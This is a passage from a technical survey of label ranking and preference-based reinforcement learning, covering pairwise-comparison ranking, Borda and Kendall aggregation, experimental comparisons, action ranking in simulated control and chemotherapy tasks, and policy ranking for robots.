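3. For each base function, compare the total weight of the arrows it supports with that of the arrows it opposes, taking into account how strongly it does so. Raise its coefficient if the support is greater and lower it if the opposition is greater.
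4. Return to step 2 until the loss stops falling.

The bound is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution. It was tested on about 66,000 Reuters articles with 103 categories. The preferences came from the category hierarchy, with an article's own categories first, closely related ones second and the rest third. Training on single arrows left an average of 6.3% of the arrows reversed in the test articles. Training on each label together with all the labels it should rank above left 4.9% reversed, even though the single-arrow loss targets this error directly.

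### Ranking by pairwise comparison

The RPC algorithm of Hüllermeier and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each pair of labels *i* and *j*, collect the training instances that have a recorded preference between them.
2. Train a binary classifier on these instances to estimate the probability that *i* ≻ₓ *j*. With *m* labels there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 classifiers.
3. For a new instance, run all the classifiers. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the estimated probability that *i* ranks above *j*, with *R*(*j*, *i*) = 1 − *R*(*i*, *j*).
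4. Calculate *S*(*i*) = Σⱼ *R*(*i*, *j*) over all the other labels *j*, and sort the labels from highest to lowest *S*.

The sum *S*(*i*) is called the Borda score, after a voting rule in which each voter gives *m* − 1 points to their first choice, *m* − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero. If *R*(*i*, *j*) is the share of voters who prefer *i* to *j*, *S*(*i*) is the average number of points *i* receives per voter. Sorting by score produces a ranking even when the separately trained classifiers make contradictory predictions.

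Although RPC needs many classifiers, training them can be faster than solving one large problem. For example, suppose *n* instances have complete rankings of ten labels, and the base algorithm's running time is quadratic in the number of examples. RPC solves 45 problems with *n* examples each, which takes time proportional to 45*n*². Constraint classification in its original form solves one problem with 90*n* examples, which takes time proportional to 8,100*n*², and each example has ten times as many features. If running time grows only linearly with the number of examples, most of RPC's advantage disappears. RPC must also store 45 classifiers, while the utility methods need ten coefficient vectors.

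### Why Borda scores minimise Spearman distance

There are many ways to turn pairwise probabilities into a ranking. Hüllermeier and colleagues justify Borda scores with a theorem. If *R*(*i*, *j*) equals the true probability P(*i* ≻ₓ *j*) for every pair, then ranking the labels by decreasing Borda score minimizes the expected squared Spearman distance from a ranking drawn from the distribution for *x*, whatever form that distribution has.

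The proof uses expected positions. A label's position in a ranking is 1 plus the number of labels above it, so the expected position of label *i* is

*s*(*i*) = 1 + Σⱼ P(*j* ≻ₓ *i*) = *m* − *S*(*i*)

A high Borda score therefore means an expected position near the top. If the prediction puts label *i* at position π(*i*), while its actual position σ(*i*) is random, the expected squared error is

E[(π(*i*) − σ(*i*))²] = Var(σ(*i*)) + (π(*i*) − *s*(*i*))²

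The variance does not depend on the prediction, so the best ranking minimises the sum of (π(*i*) − *s*(*i*))² over all labels. Suppose a prediction puts *i* at position *q* and *j* at an earlier position *p*, although *s*(*i*) is smaller than *s*(*j*). Swapping them lowers the sum by 2(*q* − *p*)(*s*(*j*) − *s*(*i*)), which is positive. No prediction with such a pair can be optimal, so the optimal ranking lists the labels by increasing expected position, or equivalently by decreasing Borda score.

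Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that it is a relatively strong assumption that the pairwise probabilities are correct. Thies and colleagues found that popular label rankers are often poorly calibrated, which suggests that this assumption often fails in practice. However, the predicted ranking depends only on the order of the Borda scores, so moderate errors in the probabilities may not change it.

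Even perfect pairwise probabilities do not determine the full distribution over rankings. If half the rankings are *abc* and half are *cba*, every pairwise probability is one half, and the same is true if half are *bac* and half are *cab*. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz conclude in *Ranking by Pairwise Comparison* that RPC cannot in general find the single most probable ranking, because splitting rankings into pairs loses the necessary information. The most probable ranking is the best prediction when only exact matches count.

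### Minimising Kendall distance

The expected Kendall distance of a predicted ranking is the sum of P(*j* ≻ₓ *i*) over all pairs in which the prediction puts *i* before *j*. Pairwise probabilities are therefore sufficient for this measure too. An RPC user can switch from one measure to the other without retraining the classifiers, though the resulting rankings can differ.

Suppose that, for some instance, 51% of rankings are *abc* and 49% are *bca*. Then *a* ranks above *b* 51% of the time, *a* ranks above *c* 51% of the time, and *b* always ranks above *c*. The Borda scores are

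*S*(*a*) = 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02

*S*(*b*) = 0.49 + 1.00 = 1.49

*S*(*c*) = 0.49 + 0.00 = 0.49

RPC predicts *bac*, a ranking that never occurs in this distribution, although a majority prefers *a* to each of the other labels. The expected distances are:

| Predicted ranking | Expected squared Spearman distance | Expected Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 2.94 | 0.98 |
| *bac* | 2.00 | 1.00 |
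| *bca* | 3.06 | 1.02 |

The Kendall distance favours *abc* because that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. The Spearman distance depends on how far each option is out of place, and putting *a* first would leave it two places out in the 49% of rankings where it comes last. The expected position of *a* is 1.98, compared with 1.51 for *b*. In voting theory, the Condorcet criterion requires that an option which beats every rival by majority should win. Borda scores do not satisfy it, which matters when the data combine people with different preferences.

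In this example the Kendall-optimal ranking is easy to find because the majority preferences contain no cycle. A ranking that follows all of them has the smaller of the two possible losses on every pair, so no other ranking can do better. If majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, any ranking must contradict at least one of these preferences. With many labels, there can be many overlapping cycles, and the task is to find the set of preferences whose reversal adds the least loss. This is the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Minimizing the Spearman distance avoids this difficulty because the distance is a sum over individual labels and their positions.

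This hardness applies to arbitrary distributions, but under a Plackett–Luce distribution, sorting the labels by weight minimises both distances. Hüllermeier and colleagues also note that real label sets are typically small enough to make the search more manageable. They cite a result that a Spearman-optimal ranking has at most five times the Kendall distance of the Kendall-optimal one, which limits the error from using the wrong measure.

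### Combining imperfect classifiers

With imperfect classifiers, the theorem no longer determines which procedure is better. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, in *Comparison of Ranking Procedures in Pairwise Preference Learning*, give an example with four labels and the true ranking *abcd*. Five classifiers give the correct label a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, but the one for *a* and *d* gives *d* a probability of 0.9. The Borda scores of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1.8, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.1, so this single error puts *b* ahead of *a*. Searching for the ranking that overrules the least total probability, which is also the Kendall-optimal ranking, recovers *abcd*. The total is 1.5 for *abcd* and 2.3 for *bacd*.

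The same paper compares the procedures in simulations with five labels. The outputs of the simulated classifiers followed a bell curve between 0 and 1, where 1 was always the correct answer. When the curve peaked at 0.7 and had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error on a rescaled Spearman distance was 0.090 for Borda scores and 0.023 for the search. When the researchers raised the standard deviation to 0.5, the errors were 0.567 for Borda scores and 0.574 for the search. Borda scores did best in most settings, but the search did better when the classifiers were strong.

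Another procedure can beat Borda scores on a Spearman measure when the classifiers' probabilities are incorrect, because the theorem then does not apply. In the first setting, the classifiers favour the correct label about 98% of the time but typically output a probability of only 0.7. Rounding every output to 0 or 1 before adding the votes also helped there, reducing the error from 0.090 to 0.050.

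For larger label sets, researchers have looked for quick approximations to the Kendall-optimal ranking. *Multi-Prototype Label Ranking with Novel Pairwise-to-Total-Rank Aggregation*, by Grbovic, Djuric and Vucetic, builds a ranking one label at a time. The algorithm takes a label with a strong remaining preference, tries it at every position in the current list and keeps the best one. On random preference matrices with ten labels, its rankings were about 3% below the optimum on the paper's measure of agreement, while rankings by Borda score were more than 10% below. The matrices had independent random entries, so they probably contained more contradictions than trained classifiers would produce.

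Grbovic and colleagues also prove that their algorithm achieves at least half of the greatest possible agreement with the pairwise preferences. This is a weak guarantee. Each preference agrees with either an arbitrary ranking or its reverse, so the better of the two also achieves at least half.

### The 2008 experiments

Hüllermeier and colleagues compared RPC with the two utility methods on ten datasets. They used linear models throughout, with logistic regression for RPC's classifiers, so that no method could gain accuracy just by fitting a more flexible function. For each method, they ran tenfold cross-validation five times. In each run, they divided the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

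The table gives the average Kendall coefficients and the training times in seconds. CC is the online version of constraint classification, and LL is log-linear label ranking.

| Dataset | Instances | Labels | Kendall, RPC | Kendall, CC | Kendall, LL | Time, RPC | Time, CC | Time, LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 150 | 3 | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| wine | 178 | 3 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
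| glass | 214 | 6 | 0.882 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| vowel | 528 | 11 | 0.647 | 0.623 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| vehicle | 846 | 4 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.770 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| spo | 2,465 | 11 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.132 | 11.0 | 343.5 | 61.8 |
| heat | 2,465 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 16.6 |
| dtt | 2,465 | 4 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.167 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 2.5 |
| cold | 2,465 | 4 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.209 | 1.2 | 20.9 | 3.0 |
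| diau | 2,465 | 7 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.321 | 4.3 | 84.0 | 27.4 |

RPC and online constraint classification were about equally accurate. On the last five datasets their coefficients differed by at most 0.006, while the standard deviations were about 0.02 to 0.04. The results were much the same under Spearman correlation, even though ranking by Borda scores is meant to minimise the Spearman distance and the other two methods come closer to minimising the Kendall distance.

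The differences in training time were larger. RPC was the fastest method on every dataset except wine, and on the spo data it was about 31 times as fast as online constraint classification. The original version of constraint classification, with a support vector machine as its binary classifier, took almost 5 hours on the vowel data and more than 7 days on spo. RPC was slower at prediction, but the longest prediction time was under a tenth of a second.

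As in the later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, none of the rankings came from human judges. In the first five datasets they came from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, so the label rankers were learning to reproduce another program's output. The other five datasets contained the yeast gene measurements. A Kendall coefficient of 0.125 means a method ordered about 56% of pairs correctly, and 0.332 means about 67%, so all three methods were only modestly better than chance on these real measurements. The experiments measure how efficiently the methods learn from such data, but not how well they predict what people prefer.

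In a further test, the researchers deleted each label from each training ranking with a fixed probability *p*. A pair survives only if both of its labels do, with probability (1 − *p*)², so deleting half the labels leaves a quarter of the pairs. All three methods handled the missing labels well. Log-linear ranking lost the least accuracy, and RPC appeared to lose slightly more than constraint classification. The researchers attribute RPC's larger loss to its fitting many more separate models, which helps when there is enough data and hurts when there isn't. They also found that a few complete rankings were roughly as useful as a larger number of incomplete ones with the same total number of pairs. The deletions were random, so the test does not cover labels that are missing because of their rank.

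### Later comparisons and guarantees

Grbovic and colleagues repeated the comparison on 22 datasets, one of which contained people's preferences among kinds of sushi. For the pairwise method, they used nonlinear classifiers and replaced Borda scores with their own aggregation algorithm. They also introduced a method that stores 100 typical instances, each with a matrix of pairwise preferences, and predicts a new instance's preferences from a weighted average of the matrices of nearby stored instances. The table shows the percentage of label pairs that each method ordered wrongly. Guessing would give 50%.

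| Method | All datasets, complete rankings | All datasets, 60% of labels missing | Sushi, complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored typical instances | 23.4 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| Pairwise classifiers | 24.6 | 27.0 | 33.5 |
| Instance-based Mallows | 24.7 | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| Instance-based Plackett–Luce | 25.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 |
| Log-linear | 32.2 | 33.1 | 45.9 |

Log-linear ranking again lost little accuracy when labels were missing, but it had the highest error when none were missing. That error is not clear evidence against learning utilities, because log-linear ranking used linear functions and the pairwise method did not. On the sushi data, even the best method put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

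Korba and colleagues treat label ranking as regression. They encode each ranking as a vector, predict a vector from the instance's features, and output the ranking whose vector is closest to the prediction. In one encoding, each pair of labels has an entry of +1 or −1 that records which label comes first. With the pairs *ab*, *ac* and *bc*, the ranking *abc* becomes (1, 1, 1) and *cab* becomes (1, −1, −1). The squared distance between these vectors is 8, four times the Kendall distance of 2, and this ratio holds for any two rankings.

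The best possible regression predicts the average vector, whose entries are 2P(*i* ≻ₓ *j*) − 1. In the 51/49 example, this vector is (0.02, 0.02, 1), and the closest ranking is *abc*. The method therefore estimates the same quantities as RPC and must solve the same NP-hard search problem. Korba and colleagues find an exact solution when there are few labels.

Their alternative, the Lehmer code, makes the search trivial. For each label, the code counts how many of the labels that precede it in a fixed list come after it in the ranking, so *bca* becomes (0, 1, 1) and *cab* becomes (0, 0, 2). The learner can round each predicted entry separately and read off a ranking. However, the guarantee is weaker than for the pairwise encoding, whose expected error approaches the lowest possible value as the regression approaches its optimum. With the Lehmer code, some extra error can remain however much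 data there is.

In experiments on six standard datasets, the pairwise encoding with a nonlinear regression reached a Kendall coefficient of 0.92 on the vowel data, compared with 0.86 for the Lehmer code and 0.85 for the instance-based Plackett–Luce method. A third encoding, designed for the Hamming distance, scored between −0.36 and 0.26 across the six datasets with the same regression method, but performed best when the researchers measured error by the Hamming distance. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) builds the choice of measure into a support vector machine, which tries to score the correct ranking above every other ranking by a margin that increases with the distance between the two rankings.

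The bounds of Korba and colleagues relate the ranking error to the regression error, but do not by themselves give the number of examples that a learner needs. Fotakis and colleagues prove such a result for incomplete rankings. Their algorithm makes one binary dataset for each pair of labels, using only the rankings that contain both, and then computes a score for each label and sorts. With high probability, the share of instances on which its output differs from the optimal ranking is at most

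*C* × OPT + ε

OPT is the error of the best classifiers in the family the user has chosen, and *C* is a constant that depends on the conditions of the problem. More data can make ε as small as desired, but cannot remove the first term if the family is unsuitable. The required number of examples grows polynomially in 1/ε and increases with the flexibility of the family. The guarantee applies to data that follow the assumed model of noise and missing labels.

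*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) extends the same methods to predictions with ties. It modifies score-based aggregation to make it less likely to force a strict order on labels that should be tied. The modified methods were competitive with the best existing algorithm on complete rankings, more accurate on incomplete ones and generally about twice as fast.

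Researchers can also get label rankings from a language model without training a label ranker. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of why people label the same item differently, uses three methods. It asks the model to rank the labels directly, to score each label from 1 to 5, or to choose one label. In the third method, it sorts all the labels by the values the model assigns to each as the first word of its answer.

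## Ranking actions in reinforcement learning

The label rankers described so far learned from datasets that already contained preferences. When the labels are actions, preferences are harder to obtain because an action's value depends on what happens after it. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) obtained preferences from simulations and used them to train a label ranker that served as the agent's policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues extended this work in 2012 with a formal framework and further experiments.

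Ranking actions is a compromise between two older approaches. Q-learning estimates the expected sum of rewards after each action, which is more information than an agent needs to choose one. Other methods train a classifier to predict only the best action in each state, which gives no information about the others. A ranking identifies the best action and shows which others are worth exploring.

Annotated chess games contain human judgements of this kind. Commentators mark moves with six symbols, from ?? for a blunder to !! for an excellent move, and use other symbols to record which side a position favours. The symbols are ordered, but they don't give the percentage of games a player would win from a position. Commentators can also judge a move and the resulting position differently, since an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat, and a bad move may miss a checkmate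 but still leave a good position. Fürnkranz and colleagues interpret the mark on a position as a judgement of the trajectory that led to it, and the mark on a move as a judgement of the trajectories that start with it.

### Comparing trajectories and policies

The framework starts with a partial order on trajectories, where τ ⊒ τ′ means that the user considers τ at least as good as τ′. The user may not be able to compare every pair. If τ ⊒ τ′ holds but τ′ ⊒ τ does not, τ is strictly better, written τ ⊐ τ′. If both hold, the trajectories are equally good, and if neither holds, they are incomparable. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no incomparable trajectories because it ranks them by their sums of rewards, and any two numbers can be compared.

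Incomparability differs from indifference. If two treatments are equally good, a slight improvement to one makes it the better one, but if one offers better survival and the other milder side effects, a slight improvement to either may not settle the choice.

A policy usually leads to different trajectories each time it is run, so comparing policies means comparing probability distributions over trajectories. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces each distribution to its expected sum of rewards. When there are no rewards, Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the distributions using stochastic dominance. When outcomes have a total order, a distribution *P* dominates *Q* if, for every outcome, the probability of that outcome or a better one is at least as high under *P* as under *Q*. The mathematician William Massey extended this definition to partial orders in 1987.

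For example, suppose there are four possible trajectories. *A* is the worst, *D* is the best, and *B* and *C* lie between them and are incomparable. One policy produces *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and another with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The comparison uses one set for each trajectory, containing everything at least as good as it:

| Set | Members | First policy | Second policy |
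|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as *A* | *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At least as good as *B* | *B*, *D* | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At least as good as *C* | *C*, *D* | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least as good as *D* | *D* | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first policy is always at least as likely as the second to achieve a given result or better, so it dominates the second. A third policy has probabilities of 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4. It has only a 0.4 probability of a result at least as good as *B*, but a 0.9 probability of one at least as good as *C*. Neither the first policy nor the third dominates the other, so they are incomparable.

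Fürnkranz and colleagues call these sets one reasonable choice, but other sets can give a different result. Suppose one policy produces *A* or *D* with equal probability, and another produces *B* or *C* with equal probability. Each policy has a 0.5 probability of reaching at least *B* and a 0.5 probability of reaching at least *C*, but only the first can reach *D*. The first policy therefore dominates, even though it produces *A*, the worst outcome, half the time and the second never does. If *A* is a patient's death, many people would choose the second policy. Adding the set {*B*, *C*, *D*} to the test would make the two policies incomparable, because the first reaches this set only half the time and the second always does.

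Under two technical conditions on the sets, dominance is transitive and so gives a partial order on policies. There may be no single best policy, so a policy counts as optimal if no other policy is strictly preferred to it.

### From policies to actions

The framework then ranks the actions in each state. Every action that some optimal policy takes there ranks first. The framework then removes all the optimal policies and finds the undominated ones among the rest, whose actions rank second, and so on. For instance, if some optimal policies turn left in a state and others turn right, the two actions tie for first. If one of the best remaining policies waits, waiting ranks second. Actions that lead to incomparable results can therefore tie, so the ranking no longer distinguishes incomparability from indifference.

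This definition is impractical to apply directly, since even 20 states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion policies. The algorithm therefore compares actions by simulation. In the definition of Cheng and colleagues, an agent prefers action *a* to action *b* in a state if

P(τ(*a*) ⊐ τ(*b*)) > P(τ(*b*) ⊐ τ(*a*))

where τ(*a*) is the random trajectory that results from taking *a* once and then following the current policy.

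Unlike dominance, this relation can contain cycles even when the comparisons of trajectories are consistent. Suppose outcomes are numbered from 1 to 9, with higher numbers better. Action *a* leads to outcome 2, 4 or 9, *b* to 1, 6 or 8, and *c* to 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each with probability 5/9. Fürnkranz and colleagues leave open when preferences between actions are enough to recover a globally optimal policy.

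### Preference-based policy iteration

The algorithm repeatedly improves a policy:

1. Start with a random policy and choose a sample of states.
2. In each sampled state, simulate the available actions. Each simulation, called a roll-out, takes the action once and then follows the current policy up to a time limit. Repeat the roll-outs for each action, because their results vary.
3. For each pair of actions, test whether the results of one are significantly better. If so, record the preference as a training example for that state.
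4. Train a label ranker on all the recorded preferences. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in every state.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when the policy is good enough, no longer improves or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The label ranker in both papers is RPC, with one classifier for each pair of actions.

The preferences in step 3 depend on the current policy. In chess, for example, sacrificing a piece may win only if the player continues correctly. The sacrifice would rank low in simulations with a weak policy but could rank higher in a later round, when the policy is better. The algorithm therefore collects new preferences in every round.

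If the environment provides numerical rewards, the test in step 3 can compare the average sum of rewards for the two actions. Alternatively, it can count how often each action led to the better trajectory and apply a sign test, which checks whether the difference between the counts is too large to be due to chance. The sign test doesn't require numerical rewards, so it also works with a partial order.

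The algorithm modifies a 2003 method by Lagoudakis and Parr, a form of approximate policy iteration that also uses roll-outs but trains a classifier to predict the best action. In the version that Fürnkranz and colleagues used for comparison, a state provides a training example only if one action is significantly better than all the others. Suppose the roll-outs show that *a* and *b* are both better than *c* and *d*, but not which of *a* and *b* is better, or which of *c* and *d*. Although both methods run the same simulations, this state gives the classifier no training example and the label ranker four of the six possible preferences.

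### Balancing a pendulum and driving out of a valley

Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested the method on two standard control problems with numerical rewards, so that they could compare it with the classifier. In the inverted pendulum task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A policy succeeded if it balanced the pole for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds). In the mountain car task, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a steep valley. A policy succeeded if it reached the goal in fewer than 75 steps.

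Both tasks normally have three actions, such as full force to the left, no force and full force to the right. The researchers also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions, which makes neighbouring actions more alike and a clearly best action less likely. They combined five numbers of sampled states, five numbers of roll-outs and three significance levels. They ran each of the 75 combinations ten times, for a total of 750 runs per task.

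They compared the classifier with two label rankers. The first ranker was trained only on preferences between a significantly best action and the others, so it had the same information as the classifier. The second was trained on every significant preference. As the number of actions grew, the second ranker had a significantly higher success rate than the other two methods, and it typically needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. Its highest success rate stayed almost constant, while those of the other two fell. Because the first ranker also used label ranking, the improvement must have come mainly from the additional preferences.

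The table shows how much of the simulated data the methods could use. The classifier's figures also apply approximately to the restricted label ranker.

| Task | Actions | States used by the classifier | States used by the full ranker | Possible preferences used by the classifier | Possible preferences used by the full ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
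| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

Nine actions form 36 pairs in each state. A state with a clear winner gives the classifier the equivalent of eight preferences, but only 27% of states in the pendulum task had a clear winner, so the classifier averaged about 2.2 preferences per sampled state. The full ranker averaged about 19.5 from the same roll-outs. Its share of usable states rose with the number of actions because the larger sets included the original three actions, so any pair of those that differed significantly in a state was still available among nine.

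The comparison probably overstates the ranker's advantage over Lagoudakis and Parr's original method. That method could also learn that an action was significantly worse than the best one when there was no clear winner, but the classifier in the experiment discarded this information. The tasks also favour the ranker, because dividing a fixed range of forces more finely produces actions with nearly identical effects. A clear winner should be more common in problems with a few very different actions.

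In a further test on the pendulum with five actions, the researchers compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state. For a given number of preferences, the success rates were about the same as with complete evaluations, but the agent had to simulate more steps to reach them. Evaluating all five actions in two states takes ten sets of roll-outs and can give 20 preferences. Comparing one pair in each of five states takes the same number of sets and can give only five. Complete evaluation is therefore more efficient when simulation is the main constraint. If people had to make the comparisons, the number of preferences would matter more, and comparing single pairs in many states could be as effective.

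### Simulated cancer treatment

The second study tested the method without numerical rewards. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a model of chemotherapy that Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had published in 2009. It describes a patient by tumour size *Y* and toxicity *X*, the harm that the drug causes. Each month for six months, the agent chooses a dose *D* of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. The state then changes as follows:

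*Y*ₜ₊₁ = *Y*ₜ + 0.15 max(*X*ₜ, *X*₀) − 1.2(*D*ₜ − 0.5)

*X*ₜ₊₁ = *X*ₜ + 0.1 max(*Y*ₜ, *Y*₀) + 1.2(*D*ₜ − 0.5)

A tumour that reaches size zero does not return. The patient's death rate at any time is e^(*Y* + *X* − 4) per month, so if *Y* + *X* stayed at 2 for a month, the risk of death in that month would be about 13%.

A patient might start with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After one month on the highest dose, the tumour size is about 0.98 and the toxicity 1.25. On the lowest dose, they are about 2.06 and 0.17. The sum is the same in both cases, so the dose has only changed how it is split between tumour size and toxicity. In later months, the doses also affect the sum, because toxicity and tumour size contribute to each other's growth at different rates.

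Zhao and colleagues had applied ordinary reinforcement learning to this model, using a reward function with four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death. They noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results. An infinitely negative reward for death would put avoiding it above every other goal, but infinite rewards break standard algorithms, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

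Fürnkranz and colleagues instead compared pairs of simulated treatments by three rules:

- If the patient survives only one treatment, that treatment is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other if neither its highest toxicity during the six months nor its final tumour size is greater. If each treatment is better on one measure, they are incomparable.

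For each pair of doses in a state, they simulated ten pairs of trajectories and recorded a preference if one dose was significantly better in a sign test at the 0.1 level. Incomparable pairs only reduced the number of training examples. The classifier method could not use this partial order, because it requires a total order of the actions.

The agent trained on 1,000 simulated patients, and the researchers tested its policy on 200 new ones. They compared it with four policies that always gave the same dose and one that chose doses at random. None of the six policies was worse than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size, as expected, since higher doses generally shrink tumours but increase toxicity.

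Mixtures of constant policies provide a stricter comparison. If half the patients always receive low doses and half always receive high doses, the average results lie halfway between those of the two policies. Some mixture of constant policies did better than choosing doses at random each month, but no mixture did better than the learned policy. The learned policy also had the best average rank for death rates, and the researchers report that the differences were significant at the 5% level.

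At least in this model, an agent can learn a useful policy from a partial order. The results do not show whether preferences work better than a numerical reward, because the comparison did not include a policy trained with one, such as Zhao and colleagues' policy.

The method assigns no number to death, but counting wins still implies a trade-off. Suppose that, in eight of ten simulated pairs, dose *a* gives lower toxicity and a smaller tumour than dose *b*. In the ninth pair the patient dies only under *a*, and in the tenth under both. The sign test favours *a* by eight wins to one, because it counts a death the same as a slightly larger tumour. Survival therefore comes first when two trajectories are compared, but not when the results are combined to choose a dose.

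### Limits of the method

The preferences between actions or trajectories came from numerical rewards in the first study and fixed rules in the second, not from people. The experiments therefore do not show how the algorithm would handle the errors and disagreements of human judges. Fürnkranz and colleagues planned to use annotated chess games, but these contain judgements of past games. The algorithm also needs new preferences for its current policy, so they suggested combining the two sources.

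The algorithm also needs a simulator that can start from any sampled state and try every action there. Cheng and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Q-learning avoids it by using the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions available in the next state. Fürnkranz and colleagues had not found an equivalent rule for transferring preferences from one state to another.

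The number of classifiers in RPC grows with the square of the number of actions, from 3 classifiers for 3 actions to 136 for 17 and 4,950 for 100. Training time depends mainly on the number of observed preferences, and finding the top action does not require running every classifier, so the main obstacle is the memory needed to store the classifiers. Other label ranking methods would avoid this problem, but they would still need a finite list of actions. For example, a car's steering angle would have to be divided into steps.

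Comparing actions can be difficult for people as well. Wirth and colleagues distinguish between the immediate and long-term effects of an action. If a judge considers only immediate effects, the agent can't tell how to weigh a good result now against a bad one later. If the judge considers long-term effects, the agent only needs to choose the preferred action in each state, but the judge has to predict how the agent will behave afterwards. Showing the judge roll-outs of a given policy makes this easier.

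Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the easiest to compare, because the judge can see what happened. The learner must then work out which actions were responsible for the result, which is called the temporal credit assignment problem. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz extended the action-ranking method to estimate this using states that appear in both trajectories. Their version may need fewer preferences, but it may infer some action preferences incorrectly.

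### Ranking whole policies

At the same 2011 conference where the first action-ranking paper appeared, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, presented a method that compares whole policies. They wanted to train robots without a simulator, especially swarms of small robots. The cost of simulating a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences make simulations less accurate. Their method repeats four steps:

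1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. An expert ranks it against the policies demonstrated earlier.
3. A learning algorithm uses the rankings to fit a function that scores policies.
4. The robot tries out new policies and selects one for the next demonstration, based on its score and on how much it differs from earlier policies.

The expert only has to know which behaviour comes closer to the goal, not how to perform the task. Since each ranking takes human effort, Akrour and colleagues aimed for a few dozen to a couple of hundred demonstrations.

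Their scoring function uses a summary of the robot's behaviour. During each demonstration, the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands, and an algorithm groups similar records into clusters. A vector μ gives the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of these fractions, *w*·μ, and a support vector machine looks for weights that satisfy

*w*·μ(better policy) − *w*·μ(worse policy) ≥ 1

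for every pair, with a penalty for violations. Suppose there are three clusters, and the expert prefers a policy with fractions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to one with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Weights of 2, 0 and −3 give scores of 1.1 and −0.6, which satisfy the condition. A high weight suggests that time spent in a cluster contributes to good behaviour. The weights can change as the policies improve, since a situation that distinguishes a promising beginner's policy may be irrelevant later.

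This is object ranking, so the function can also score policies that the expert has never seen. The method requires neither a list of actions nor a way to return the robot to a chosen state. However, the robot must try many policies between demonstrations, and each judgement covers a whole demonstration instead of a single decision. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a robot searching for a target in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements.

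Their 2012 follow-up, *APRIL*, changed how the robot selects the next demonstration. According to Wirth and colleagues, it accounts for both of the expert's possible answers and chooses the demonstration for which the preferred option has the highest expected utility. A demonstration that is very likely to lose is therefore a poor choice, because it would leave the current best one in place.

### Learning a policy, a preference model or a utility

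Wirth and colleagues classify methods by what they learn from the comparisons. Some methods learn a policy directly. One of these, from 2012, assigns each possible policy a probability, which is higher if the policy's trajectories resemble the preferred trajectories more than the rejected ones. It requires a meaningful measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many domains. Another keeps a set of candidate policies and estimates how often the trajectories of one are preferred to those of another. This method requires no distance measure, but it requires new comparisons for every new pair of policies.

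Other methods learn a preference model that predicts which of two actions is better in a given state. The survey places the action-ranking method of Fürnkranz and colleagues in this group.

The largest group of methods learns a utility function that assigns numbers to trajectories, or to states and actions, and then looks for a policy with high expected utility. This group accounts for 11 of the 15 entries in the survey's summary table. The method of Akrour and colleagues belongs to it, despite the paper's title, because it fits a scoring function and then uses that function to search for policies.

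A utility function can score new trajectories without further input from the expert, so an agent can practise many times between comparisons. If it assigns utilities to individual states and actions, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can use them as rewards. However, errors in the estimated utilities can affect the policy, and the function has to rank even incomparable trajectories. Some utility methods also needed an expert to choose features in advance. A 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues used a deep neural network instead, which allowed more complex utility functions but required many comparisons.

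## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

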